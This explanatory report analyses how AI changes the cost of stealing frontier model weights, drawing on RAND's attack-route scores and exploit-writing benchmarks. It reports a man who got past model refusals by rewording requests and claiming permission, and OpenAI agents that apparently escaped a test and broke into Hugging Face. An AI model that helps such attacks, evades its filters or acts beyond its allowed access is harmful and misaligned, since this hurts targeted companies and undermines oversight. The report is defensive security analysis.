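# Which Ways of Stealing AI Model Weights Get Cheaper with AI, and Which Do Not

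## What weight theft involves and how attackers are ranked

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Developers such as Anthropic keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the model without getting a copy. Weight theft is copying the weights without the owner's permission. A thief can get closer to them by hacking, deceiving or bribing staff, tampering with supplies, entering buildings or intercepting signals. AI lowers the cost of some of these routes much more than others.

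A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) put the size of such a model's file in the terabytes and expected it to grow. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, estimated that a thief who wants a frontier model within two months would have to transfer about 2 terabytes a month. That is roughly six megabits a second, which many home connections could carry. The file's size therefore protects it mainly where somebody limits or watches the traffic leaving the data centre. Size also prevents an engineer from leaving the office with the weights memorised, which Nevo and colleagues pointed out is possible with a model's architecture (the layout that its designers fix before training).

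Stealing weights is attractive partly because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's figures, now more than two years old, were a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

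The other attraction of stealing weights is being able to use the model without the owner's supervision. A company that keeps its weights can put safeguards between the user and the model. Once the user holds the weights, those safeguards are "effectively meaningless", said Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The article is about models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a thief with a stolen file is in the same position as someone who has downloaded one of those models.

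Criminals already steal access to models on a large scale, which is a more limited crime than stealing the weights. Google's researchers describe cases in which attackers take over cloud accounts or access keys and run models at the victim's expense (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). One supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. But the model stays with its owner, and the victim can end the access by revoking the keys. Revoking keys would not stop someone who had copied the weights. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, also doesn't copy the weights. Three US agencies accuse China-based companies of distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*,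 2026).

The weights also sit in more than one place. Nevo and colleagues considered five settings: the machines on which training runs, the research environment where staff fine-tune and study finished models, deployment for the company's own use, the public service that answers customers, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Each setting has its own machines and its own people who work with or near the weights, and a thief has to breach only the least secure one. With on-premises deployment, the developer may have no say over who works in the building. The number of people with access matters a lot. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies could interact with weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens,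 while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, the researchers compiled 38 "attack vectors", or routes. They included a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system. They also included a few newer or more secret methods based on expert testimony, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge.

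The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 routes in total, cover ordinary hacking and the deception that goes with it: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials (passwords, keys and logins that already work), undermining the access control system, and bypassing the primary security system, for instance through a forgotten and less protected copy. A fifth category, AI-specific attacks, has five routes, including flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model through its public interface. The remaining 18 routes, almost half the total, fall outside what most people would call hacking. They belong to four categories: nontrivial access to data or networks (wiretaps, signals that leak from hardware, networks with no outside connection), unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (bribery,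 extortion and the placing of job candidates).

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

Which attackers can use a given route depends on their resources. Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, since a capable state may run cheap, low-priority operations as well as expensive ones. They paired each class with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, and listed benchmark measures that should roughly achieve each level.

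| Class | Team | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples from the matching level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: multifactor login, commercial security products |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
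| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or sensitive access from within | SL3: interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
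| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | SL5: a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The classes are cut-off points on a continuum, and each has all the capabilities of the classes below it. OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal group and a single disgruntled employee because defending against either costs about the same, although they have few means in common. The group relies heavily on money, staff and time, which matter little to an employee who already has the access that outsiders must work to get. By definition, an organisation at SL2 is not protected against insiders.

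Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5, the top of the scale, was not possible when their report appeared, that the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop, and that an AI company would probably need help from the national security community. Dean defined the levels more precisely, requiring a 95% chance of withstanding a given class of attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. By that standard he put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024 and thought that Google might be at level 3. These were one forecaster's guesses, and they are old. OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to an unnamed person cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The same article describes years of staff complaints that too many people inside the company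 could see too much.

### The feasibility score

Nevo and colleagues scored each pairing of route and attacker class from 1 to 5 by the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

A step counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps must follow. For example, running code on an employee's machine counts if it opens a way towards the weights, but not if the machine has no useful permissions. The researchers assumed that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim has that defence. Where a class contains very different attackers, the score describes the one best suited to the route.

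A score of 4 therefore does not mean a 60 to 80% chance of losing the weights. Three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed only about half the time. But ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance, give almost a 90% chance of at least one success. The scores also assume that the victim is an average company, so they are too high for any developer that is better defended, as the leading ones ought to be.

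The score combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to use it, and the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and the risk. An armed break-in may therefore score low for a state that has plenty of soldiers, because the state would not dare to do it. Cheaper labour from AI does not help an attacker who holds back out of fear of the consequences. The score also does not show how much an attack costs. AI could halve the working hours a route takes without changing its score, if the attacker's chance of success stayed within the same 20-point band.

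Nine routes score 1 for all three lower classes of attacker and above 1 for at least one class of state attacker. (The count in the paper's text is eight.) Seven of the nine depend on getting into buildings, defeating or listening in on hardware, or having influence over people or the company itself. The other two are planting backdoors in security products and extracting a model through its interface. So most of the difference between states and criminal gangs on this list comes from something other than hacking skill, which matters for judging the effect of AI.

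### Where the experts agreed and where they did not

Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. After several rounds of feedback and in-person workshops, the researchers settled on scores that reflect what they called a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average. They set aside any claim that known cases contradicted. A score is therefore firmer where the experts agreed more closely.

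The experts mostly agreed about the four categories of ordinary hacking, except for direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a large stock of software flaws that vendors do not yet know about. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks, and especially on side channels (information that leaks from a machine's physical behaviour). They agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific routes was large and that insiders are a serious source of risk, though they differed on how feasible particular human routes are. Their views converged more for OC1 to OC3 than for states.

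Nevo and colleagues linked the wider spread to subjects that academics seldom study and to methods that few attackers use. That seems right, and it means that scores deserve the least confidence for the 18 routes outside hacking and AI-specific attacks, which depend most on people and physical presence. Only two of the 32 interviewees were specialists in insider threats. Experts disagreed even more about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

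### The public record

As of mid-November 2026, no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public, though models have leaked. Nevo and colleagues knew of one leak that made a leading model of its day impossible to recall, and of a second that might qualify. They cited press reports on Meta's language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

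Several breaches at AI companies have not reached model weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

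In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device in a conference room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted, in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, that the charge is under a recording statute and does not allege trade secret theft. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, has said he is "90% sure" Chinese spies are inside them, but nobody has confirmed this.

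The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but did not tell the public. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would also have good reason to run it secretly. However, the lack of a confirmed case is not evidence of a hidden theft either. Because there is no known theft of frontier weights to check estimates for the 38 routes against, the evidence has to come from thefts of other things, tests and expert judgement.

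## How to tell whether AI makes a route cheaper

To judge whether AI makes a route cheaper, one has to know the route's costs and which of them AI can reduce. An AI model may write good phishing emails, for example, but the thief may also need a person inside the company, a way into a building or control of a cable, and AI supplies none of these. Researchers use the term "AI uplift" for the gain an attacker gets from AI, compared with the same attacker without it. A route's exposure is how much that uplift lowers its cost or raises its chance of success.

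### Six things an attacker pays for

| Input | What it covers in weight theft | Direct effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Hours spent studying the target, finding flaws, writing code and messages | Large |
| Software tooling | Malicious programs, exploits (working code that uses a flaw), tools for running an operation | Large, since tools are mostly stored labour |
| Money paid to people | Bribes, and pay for recruits who take jobs at the company | Small |
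| Physical presence | Somebody in the data centre, the office or a supplier's warehouse | Almost none |
| Territory or legal power | Authority over the cables, companies and courts of a country | None |
| Risk of being caught | Arrest, retaliation, loss of methods that the victim discovers | Unclear |

AI cuts the first two directly because their product is text or code, which a model can write. It helps less with money paid to people, because a model can draft the approach to an employee but the employee still sets the price of betraying the company. AI helps least with territory. Nevo and colleagues warn that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and software does not give a foreign gang that advantage.

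The risk of being caught is the hardest of the six to classify. AI may help an intruder stay hidden, but it also encourages more attempts, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to detect the intruder. Capable attackers also have reason to be careful because each use of a valuable software flaw may reveal it and make it useless for other operations.

The share of an attack's cost that goes to skilled labour also depends on the attacker. Estimates commonly assume that the attacker starts from scratch. Nevo and colleagues, for example, give a figure of $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A state that paid for the exploit in an earlier operation can reuse it for much less. Skilled labour is then a small part of the cost of its next theft, so AI saves the state less than it would save a newcomer who would otherwise have to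 pay the full $500,000.

### Costs that fall and costs that stay

Suppose that a route costs 1 in total, and that a share *s* of this pays for work that AI makes *k* times cheaper. The remaining 1 − *s* does not change, so the new cost is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI makes some of the work on a route ten times cheaper (*k* = 10). If that work accounts for nine tenths of the original cost (*s* = 0.9), the new cost is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, an 81% reduction. If it accounts for only one tenth (*s* = 0.1), the new cost is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the original, a 9% reduction.

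Better AI does not close this gap. If AI makes the work a hundred times cheaper, the two costs become 0.109 and 0.901, and they can never fall below 0.1 and 0.9. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. Even in the first route, the part that AI does not make cheaper goes from 10% of the total cost to more than half.

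The formula gives every input a price, but some routes are impossible without a particular input, however cheap the others are. A person inside the company or access to a building can be such a gating input. For these inputs, multiplying the chances that each step succeeds is more useful than adding up costs. Suppose a theft has three steps with invented success probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, each assuming the earlier steps have worked. The whole theft succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009. If AI raises the first two probabilities to 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

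That is nine times better, but the theft still fails more than nine times out of ten. Even if AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could not exceed 0.1. Repeated attempts help only if each one has a new chance of getting past the third step. If that step needs an insider and the attacker has none, every attempt fails there.

### Where the effort goes in a hacking operation

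To apply the cost formula to real attacks, we need a value for *s*, and a Google DeepMind team has come closest to supplying one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger of AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or demanding. It proposes tracking these costs the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks.

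To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, and chose seven attack types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They divided each attack into the seven stages of a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds the malicious code or document (weaponisation), delivers it, uses a flaw to make it run (exploitation), installs software that gives lasting access, controls the machine remotely, and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data.

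Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. For each stage, they estimated the person-days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of medium skill would need without AI. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks, while one expert assessed each of the other six and a second commented. The team converted person-days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

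| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponisation and reconnaissance together make up 55% of the average cost. If AI made only these two stages ten times cheaper (again an invented figure), the formula gives a new cost of 0.45 + 0.055 of the old one, or about half. To get much below that, AI would also have to cut the cost of the other five stages, most of which are also done at a keyboard.

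The shares are rough because a single case can dominate a sample of thirteen. Leaving out SolarWinds cuts the average cost of the last stage from $525,000 to $16,500. More important for weight theft, the experts priced only person-days and direct expenses, not the risk of prison. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose their attack types partly because AI would probably help with them. The method is good for comparing stages within a hacking operation, but it can't show how hacking compares with bribery or burglary, because the sample included neither.

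One of the seven types, the man-in-the-middle attack, comes close to the interception routes on RAND's list. The attacker sits between two parties and reads or alters what passes between them. Rodriguez and colleagues list gaining a position on the network path as a bottleneck, and suggest that AI could identify good positions automatically. AI might reduce the labour of finding the right cable, but getting access to it may still require a warrant or digging.

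The team also tested a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the twelve hard ones. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%), and the researchers concluded that AI of that time mostly added speed and scale. Those scores are now out of date. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, the kind of work the 2025 model did worst. The cost shares should age more slowly than the scores, because they describe what the work took without AI.

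### Which steps become more likely to succeed

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers the steps of an attack as well as its cost. The team, led from the organisation SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs (RAND's class OC1) to espionage by the most capable states (OC5). Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

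The chance of success is itself a product. The researchers split each attack into "tactics", the 14 goals under which the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK sorts what attackers do. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails, so they multiplied the tactics' chances of success. They first used incident data and expert review to set values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they estimated how each value would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They computed the results for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical one that had mastered the benchmarks.

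Human experts could not fill in thousands of values. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they estimated one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The team then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate all nine scenarios in the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

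With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. Uplift did not rise or fall steadily with the attacker's class. Among the tactics, the chance of success rose most for execution (getting malicious code to run), initial access (getting in) and impact (the final damage, such as encrypting files). Lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others) and privilege escalation (gaining greater rights on a system) also stood out in the detailed analysis. Impact matters little to someone who only wants to copy a file, but a thief stealing weights over the network may well need the other four tactics.

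The remaining nine tactics gained less. They include reconnaissance, evading defences, collecting data and exfiltration (copying it out of the victim's network). Their low ranking partly reflects how the researchers built the models. They gave a tactic zero credit in any scenario that did not include it. They sometimes treated reconnaissance as always successful and counted failures there as fewer attempts. They also did not ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already at least 85%. A step that nearly always works cannot become much more likely to succeed, even if AI makes it far cheaper.

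That explains why the two studies seem to conflict. Reconnaissance is the second most expensive stage in the DeepMind survey but shows one of the smaller gains in the other study. An attacker may spend weeks on research that rarely fails outright, in which case AI lowers the cost without changing the chance of success.

Murray and colleagues' division of credit among the steps shows where AI has helped, but the step that still stops the attacker may rank last. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Here, a step's credit reduces to the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success with AI to its chance without, scaled so that the absolute values of all the credits add up to 100%. In the invented chain above, AI triples the chance of success at each of the first two steps, so each gets 50%. The third step gets nothing, even though it keeps the theft's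 overall chance of success below 0.1.

State espionage is the scenario most relevant to weight theft, but its result is the least trustworthy. Expected damage fell when the spies used the AI of October 2025. The AI estimators' stated reason was that such tools would cause friction for experts and might mislead them. Murray and colleagues also found that the estimators' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't help spies.

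In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied through the model, the experts' figures for the rise in total risk were much larger than the AI's, in places by more than a factor of ten. The ranking of tactics depends on probabilities, where the AI and the experts agreed more closely. But the comparison covers only one scenario, and both groups could be wrong even where they agree. One expert also gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the value without it, apparently having ignored the baseline.

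Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attack), a limitation Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The study's largest uplift, for phishing, is therefore extrapolated from tests of hacking skill. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them so that others can see exactly where they disagree.

### What the attacker already has

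Both studies vary the AI and hold the attacker's other means fixed. CSIS focuses on those other means, using the image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a certain harm becomes feasible for a certain actor, and the ladder is everything the actor has for reaching it: expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, access, and authority. AI adds rungs to a ladder that is already partly built, so the same model can matter enormously to one actor and hardly at all to another.

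The chain shows how this works for weight theft. The attackers below are invented, and AI lifts any software step to 0.9.

| Invented attacker | Two software steps | Access step | Chance before AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with no access | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| Insider with little hacking skill | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| Expert team with no access | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

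The insider and the expert team start with the same chance of success. AI multiplies the insider's chance by nine, to nearly three in four, but doesn't improve the team's. It also multiplies the novice's chance by nine, but only raises it to where the other two began. Describing attackers as "nine times more effective" with AI would therefore be accurate for both the insider and the novice, but would give little indication of which is the greater threat.

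CSIS's examples come mostly from outside computing, where the missing steps are easier to see. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step physical work. These results are only an analogy for weight theft, and the models in the trial are more than a year old, but AI measurably improved the written part of the task, while the trial found no significant improvement in the physical part.

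The ladder image wrongly suggests that rungs are interchangeable and that enough of them will get anyone to the top. More coding skill does not replace a door key. CSIS allows for this by asking evaluators to list the human interventions and physical constraints that remain, along with the bottleneck that the model weakens and the means the actor already has.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that its members' safety frameworks concentrate on whether a model lets people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks. The frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced groups. The Forum reasons that such groups may get less immediate value from the tools, but adds that they may be able to do the most harm. That omission matters for weight theft because a state service that can already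 place people and tap lines may lack only a few software skills. In that case, it resembles the insider in the table more than the expert team.

### The routes RAND expected to change quickly

In RAND's table of feasibility scores, Nevo and colleagues put an asterisk beside each route whose nature they believed "could change very rapidly". Seven of the 38 routes have one: social engineering, password guessing and cracking, and the five AI-specific routes (flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate tampering with its supply chain, prompts that make a model run code, model extraction and model distillation). The table's note gives no reasons, and a rapid change need not come from attackers using AI. The AI-specific routes were new in 2024 and had few real cases, so they could change for many reasons.

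Of the predictions marked with an asterisk, the one for social engineering has held up best. Nevo and colleagues expected spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person or organisation) to be among the first attack methods that AI would improve, because language models were already automating it. Murray and colleagues' estimators later gave phishing the largest uplift of any scenario, although this is agreement between two sets of judgements. Distillation has also become more prominent, as the US agencies' accusations show.

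Password guessing is a stranger choice, because Nevo and colleagues say attackers can fully automate it for dollars at most per attack. By the cost formula, AI can cut almost nothing from the cost of a route that uses so little labour. AI could still raise the success rate by making better guesses, but neither study measured that.

The asterisks missed software attacks. RAND gave none to finding and exploiting zero-days or to expanding illegitimate access, which includes gaining further rights once inside. Both consist almost wholly of skilled labour, so separating labour from other costs would have shown even in 2024 that AI could make them cheaper. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had done both at Hugging Face without a human operator. RAND's scale did leave little room for the strongest attackers' scores to rise, since ten-person criminal groups already scored 4 for zero-days and both classes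 of state attacker scored 5. Any large change would have to appear among amateurs and lone professionals, who scored 1 and 2. RAND also warned in general terms that new tools could make existing attacks more accessible and that its scores might underestimate the threat.

A less obvious omission is a poorly secured way in, such as a password-reset procedure or an administrator's login. Nevo and colleagues gave this route no asterisk and a score of 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. Their description closely fits a high *s*, because they say an attacker must search systematically and meticulously, which takes time, but the rest should be fairly easy if the mistake is there.

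No physical, human-intelligence or interception route has an asterisk either. That fits the cost split, since those routes depend on people, places and legal power. But leaving them unmarked is a judgement that none of these studies tested, and RAND's experts disagreed most about these categories.

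## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Most large programs contain flaws their makers have not noticed, and some of these flaws let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. For a weight thief, that machine might be an employee's laptop, an internet-facing server, or one of the computers that hold the model. The attacker has to find a flaw, judge whether it is useful, build a working exploit, and use it before the victim installs a fix.

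Before language models, building the exploit took the scarcest labour. Computers already did much of the work of finding flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, had run for years on popular open-source projects. But to turn a crash into control of the machine, an attacker has to work out how the program arranges its memory and then get past several layers of defence. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, note that this has stayed difficult for human researchers despite decades of study. Judging whether a flaw was usable took much the same expertise, because the surest proof is a working exploit. Using the exploit in time then depended on how fast the experts worked.

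*Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection most organisations got from the shortage of expert hackers. A small company was fairly safe because those hackers had better targets. Frontier AI developers are among the better targets, so scarcity only limited how many groups could make a serious attempt on them.

### The 2024 scores

RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, show the effect of that scarcity.

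| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The states score at or near the top of the scale on every line, so the main question is how much AI raises the scores of the three classes below them.

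### From a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym is the broadest test of exploit writing so far. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, an AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to write an exploit that reads a secret that should be inaccessible. A second AI checks that the agent used the given flaw and not an easier one.

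| Model | Solved, of 898 | Solved with standard defences on | Cost per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 45 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 | about $260 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 | about $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 0 | about $1,300 |

The last column is the cost per working exploit, calculated as Wang and colleagues' average cost per attempt times 898, divided by the number of successes. GPT-5.5 costs more per attempt than GPT-5.4 but succeeds more than twice as often, so each working exploit costs less.

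In the main run, the researchers switched off the standard defences that real targets use, such as random placement of code in memory. When they repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview lost more than two thirds of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost more than four fifths. GPT-5.5's original bill works out to about $1,500 for each of its 21 surviving exploits, not counting the repeat runs. That is still within the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for a lone professional.

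Other features of the test lower the scores. Some of the 898 flaws probably can't be exploited. The benchmark's developers estimate that 60 to 70% can be, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, Mythos Preview solved more than a quarter of the exploitable ones. Each agent also had only one attempt per flaw. In longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours.

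ExploitBench, a smaller test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is harder because it keeps on V8's internal sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in the standard setup did so for any flaw. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out an approach that one of the benchmark's designers had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude tests itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the results.

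These costs aren't comparable to the $500,000 that RAND quotes for an exploit that runs code through Chrome. That price covers a flaw that nobody has fixed and a way through the rest of the browser's defences, whereas the benchmarks start from a flaw that somebody has already found and end once the engine is exploited.

Most of the evidence on OpenAI's later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from tests of whole intrusions, in which writing an exploit is only one of the tasks. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten scenarios. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

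### Who can use such a model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI puts safety filters on its public models. Wang and colleagues switched those filters back on for GPT-5.5 and found that they blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent took any action. A thief without special access would therefore have to get past the filters or use a model without them.

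Tricking AI models into helping with attacks has worked, at least with older models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his own CV on a server he was using for the attacks. He gave the models vague prompts, told them he had permission for the work, and let them identify flaws, write exploit code and collect data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request.

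The other option is an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Anthropic, a competitor with no obvious reason to flatter Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But the article doesn't give the number of attempts or the flaws involved, and Z.ai's own figures show a wider gap. In six-hour runs of ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, solved 247 (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports both). On ExploitBench they scored 54.4% and 78.0%. Z.ai did report a narrow lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, though Baptista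 and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have nearly exhausted that test, so a lead there means little.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by about four months. AISI found the same lag for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Secrecy about a new model therefore gives defenders only months before an unsupervised equivalent is available.

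### Finding flaws nobody knows about

AI was already good at finding flaws before it could exploit many of them. In early 2026 Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, 2026). It then tried several hundred times to exploit the flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine and succeeded only twice, according to Anthropic. Around the same time the start-up AISLE found 12 previously unknown flaws, one dating from 1998, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL (Help Net Security, *The exploit gap is closing*, 2026). Anthropic later said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across the major operating systems and browsers.

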